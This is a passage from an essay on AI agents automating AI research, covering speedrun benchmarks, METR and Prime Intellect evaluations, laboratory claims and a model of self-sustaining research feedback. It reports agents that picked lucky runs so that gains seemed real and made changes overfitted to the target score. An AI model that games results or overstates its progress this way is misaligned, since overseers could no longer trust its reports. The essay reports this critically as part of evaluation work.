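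He thought the results would be "incremental bumps to performance", because programs would quickly exhaust the value of each idea that people supplied. People would then concentrate on strategy and leave the details to machines. In the same passage, he also said the process might produce a "hard takeoff" in performance, a very steep, self-reinforcing rise. The two predictions seem incompatible unless many small gains can add up to a takeoff.

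In the speedrun, people's incremental improvements have added up to a large gain. METR classed most of the first 77 records as shallow or moderate, and estimated that these alone made training about 21 times faster. If agents could produce improvements of that kind without people, those improvements would be important even though they are incremental.

### Agents on the speedrun

An AI agent here is a language model that can edit files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce improvements people had already made. Each of its 19 tasks gave the agent the program behind one record and asked it to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with a hint. The best agents recovered less than half of the human speed-up.

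By March 2026, four speedrun records were credited to an AI agent together with a person. One agent, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how much the people helped or how many attempts failed.

METR then had its own agents work without help. It started six models from the 78th record, gave each agent 32 GPUs, and let it spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but they had selected lucky runs, and the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

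The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only half to three fifths of those gains. He rejected others as too closely fitted to the target, such as a rule that stopped training as soon as the loss reached 3.28. He liked a few of the ideas but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which is almost exactly what Donoho means by tweaks.

To compare the agents' cost with that of human work, METR also estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person would make the same progress, so the agent is better value only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but the estimate ranges from $120 to $14,400 if the human cost is between $1,000 and $10,000 per 1 per cent. METR's agents also ran many wasteful experiments,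 which made them look more expensive than they need to be.

The company Prime Intellect used a different track of the speedrun, in which entrants mainly change the optimiser and the score is the number of training steps. In May 2026 Prime Intellect reported that agents had reduced the number of steps to 2,930 after about 10,000 runs, compared with the human record of 2,990. But the agents struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. By August human entrants had claimed a record of 2,600.

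Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published that month, tested 18 models without internet access. The models started from a well-tuned program that needed 3,290 steps. The table gives the best result for some of the models.

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
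| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |

Fable 5 did far better than the two best models in METR's tests, so METR's July results may already understate what agents can do. But METR's task was harder, because its agents had to improve a nearly current record, while Prime Intellect's started far enough behind the human record that many known improvements were available to them.

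None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully. They reran experiments with doubtful results, retried failed ideas after changing other parts of the program, and removed changes that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. This goes beyond a simple search through settings, but it's still close to what Donoho predicted.

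An automated system has also beaten a community on a similar task. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent tries to train the best small model it can in five minutes on one GPU. Dozens of people later pooled the work of hundreds of agents on this task. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its system beat their best result, even when it started from a plain transformer. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or about 3 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and Recursive admits that its models may already have learned many of the public techniques.

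### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published a much larger figure. It gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make the program faster. Anthropic reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* repeats the 52-fold figure as evidence that AI can now speed up its own development.

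The number is hard to compare with METR's 1.5 per cent. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal test runs on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. Its starting program also hasn't already been improved by dozens of competitors. An agent can do very well on such a task by applying known techniques, and METR warns that doing so doesn't show the agent can improve a method that experts have already refined.

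Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, although METR reportedly estimated about a doubling by November 2026. Either way, the effect on the whole company was far smaller than 52-fold. Researchers also have to choose what to work on, wait for large experiments and interpret the results, so making one step much faster may save little time overall.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

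Better models can help to find better training methods, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate without more researchers or more compute. They measure each connection by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The acceleration sustains itself if:

(direct effect of better methods on the rate of discovery) + (effect of better methods on AI ability × effect of AI ability on the rate of discovery) > 1

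The first term is usually below 1, because ideas become harder to find. If it were 0.6, the product of the other two effects would have to be more than 0.4 for the sum to exceed 1.

One analysis based on Epoch AI's capabilities index calculates that, for the feedback loop between AI and AI research to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Its rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. Over ten points, 9 per cent would multiply productivity by about 2.4 and 15 per cent by about 4. The analysis concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The estimate depends heavily on what engineers say about their own productivity, so the distance from the threshold is very uncertain.

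The speedrun gives one reason to think the threshold could be lower in some areas. METR found that a 1 per cent improvement took about the same amount of work when the record was three minutes as when it was half that. In Cunningham's model, this would make the first term about 1, so even a little help from AI would be enough. But METR doubts that the amount of work would stay constant over a wider range, and the result covers only a small part of AI research.

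### Where the explanations begin to overlap

AI agents that run experiments need a program they can run and change, data to run it on, and a score that shows whether the change helped. Donoho's three practices provide these through shared code, shared data and public benchmarks. A contest can also help train the agents. Bakouch (2026) points out in *the era of (auto) research* that beating the last record can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

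Agents also use a lot of compute. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of METR's runs, whereas the human contributor who complained of a bottleneck was short of ideas. With shared code and a fixed score, a laboratory can get better methods by spending money on compute. Someone who credits scale could attribute those methods to the spending, and Donoho could attribute them to the shared workflow. Both would be partly right, and dividing the credit would be even harder than it was for the transformer.

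AI agents that run experiments could weaken the case for publishing, because a company could run thousands of them on private code and keep every improvement to itself. So far, the agents depend on public code and research. Those in Prime Intellect's August test had no internet access, but they started from a public program and ran on models trained on years of published research.
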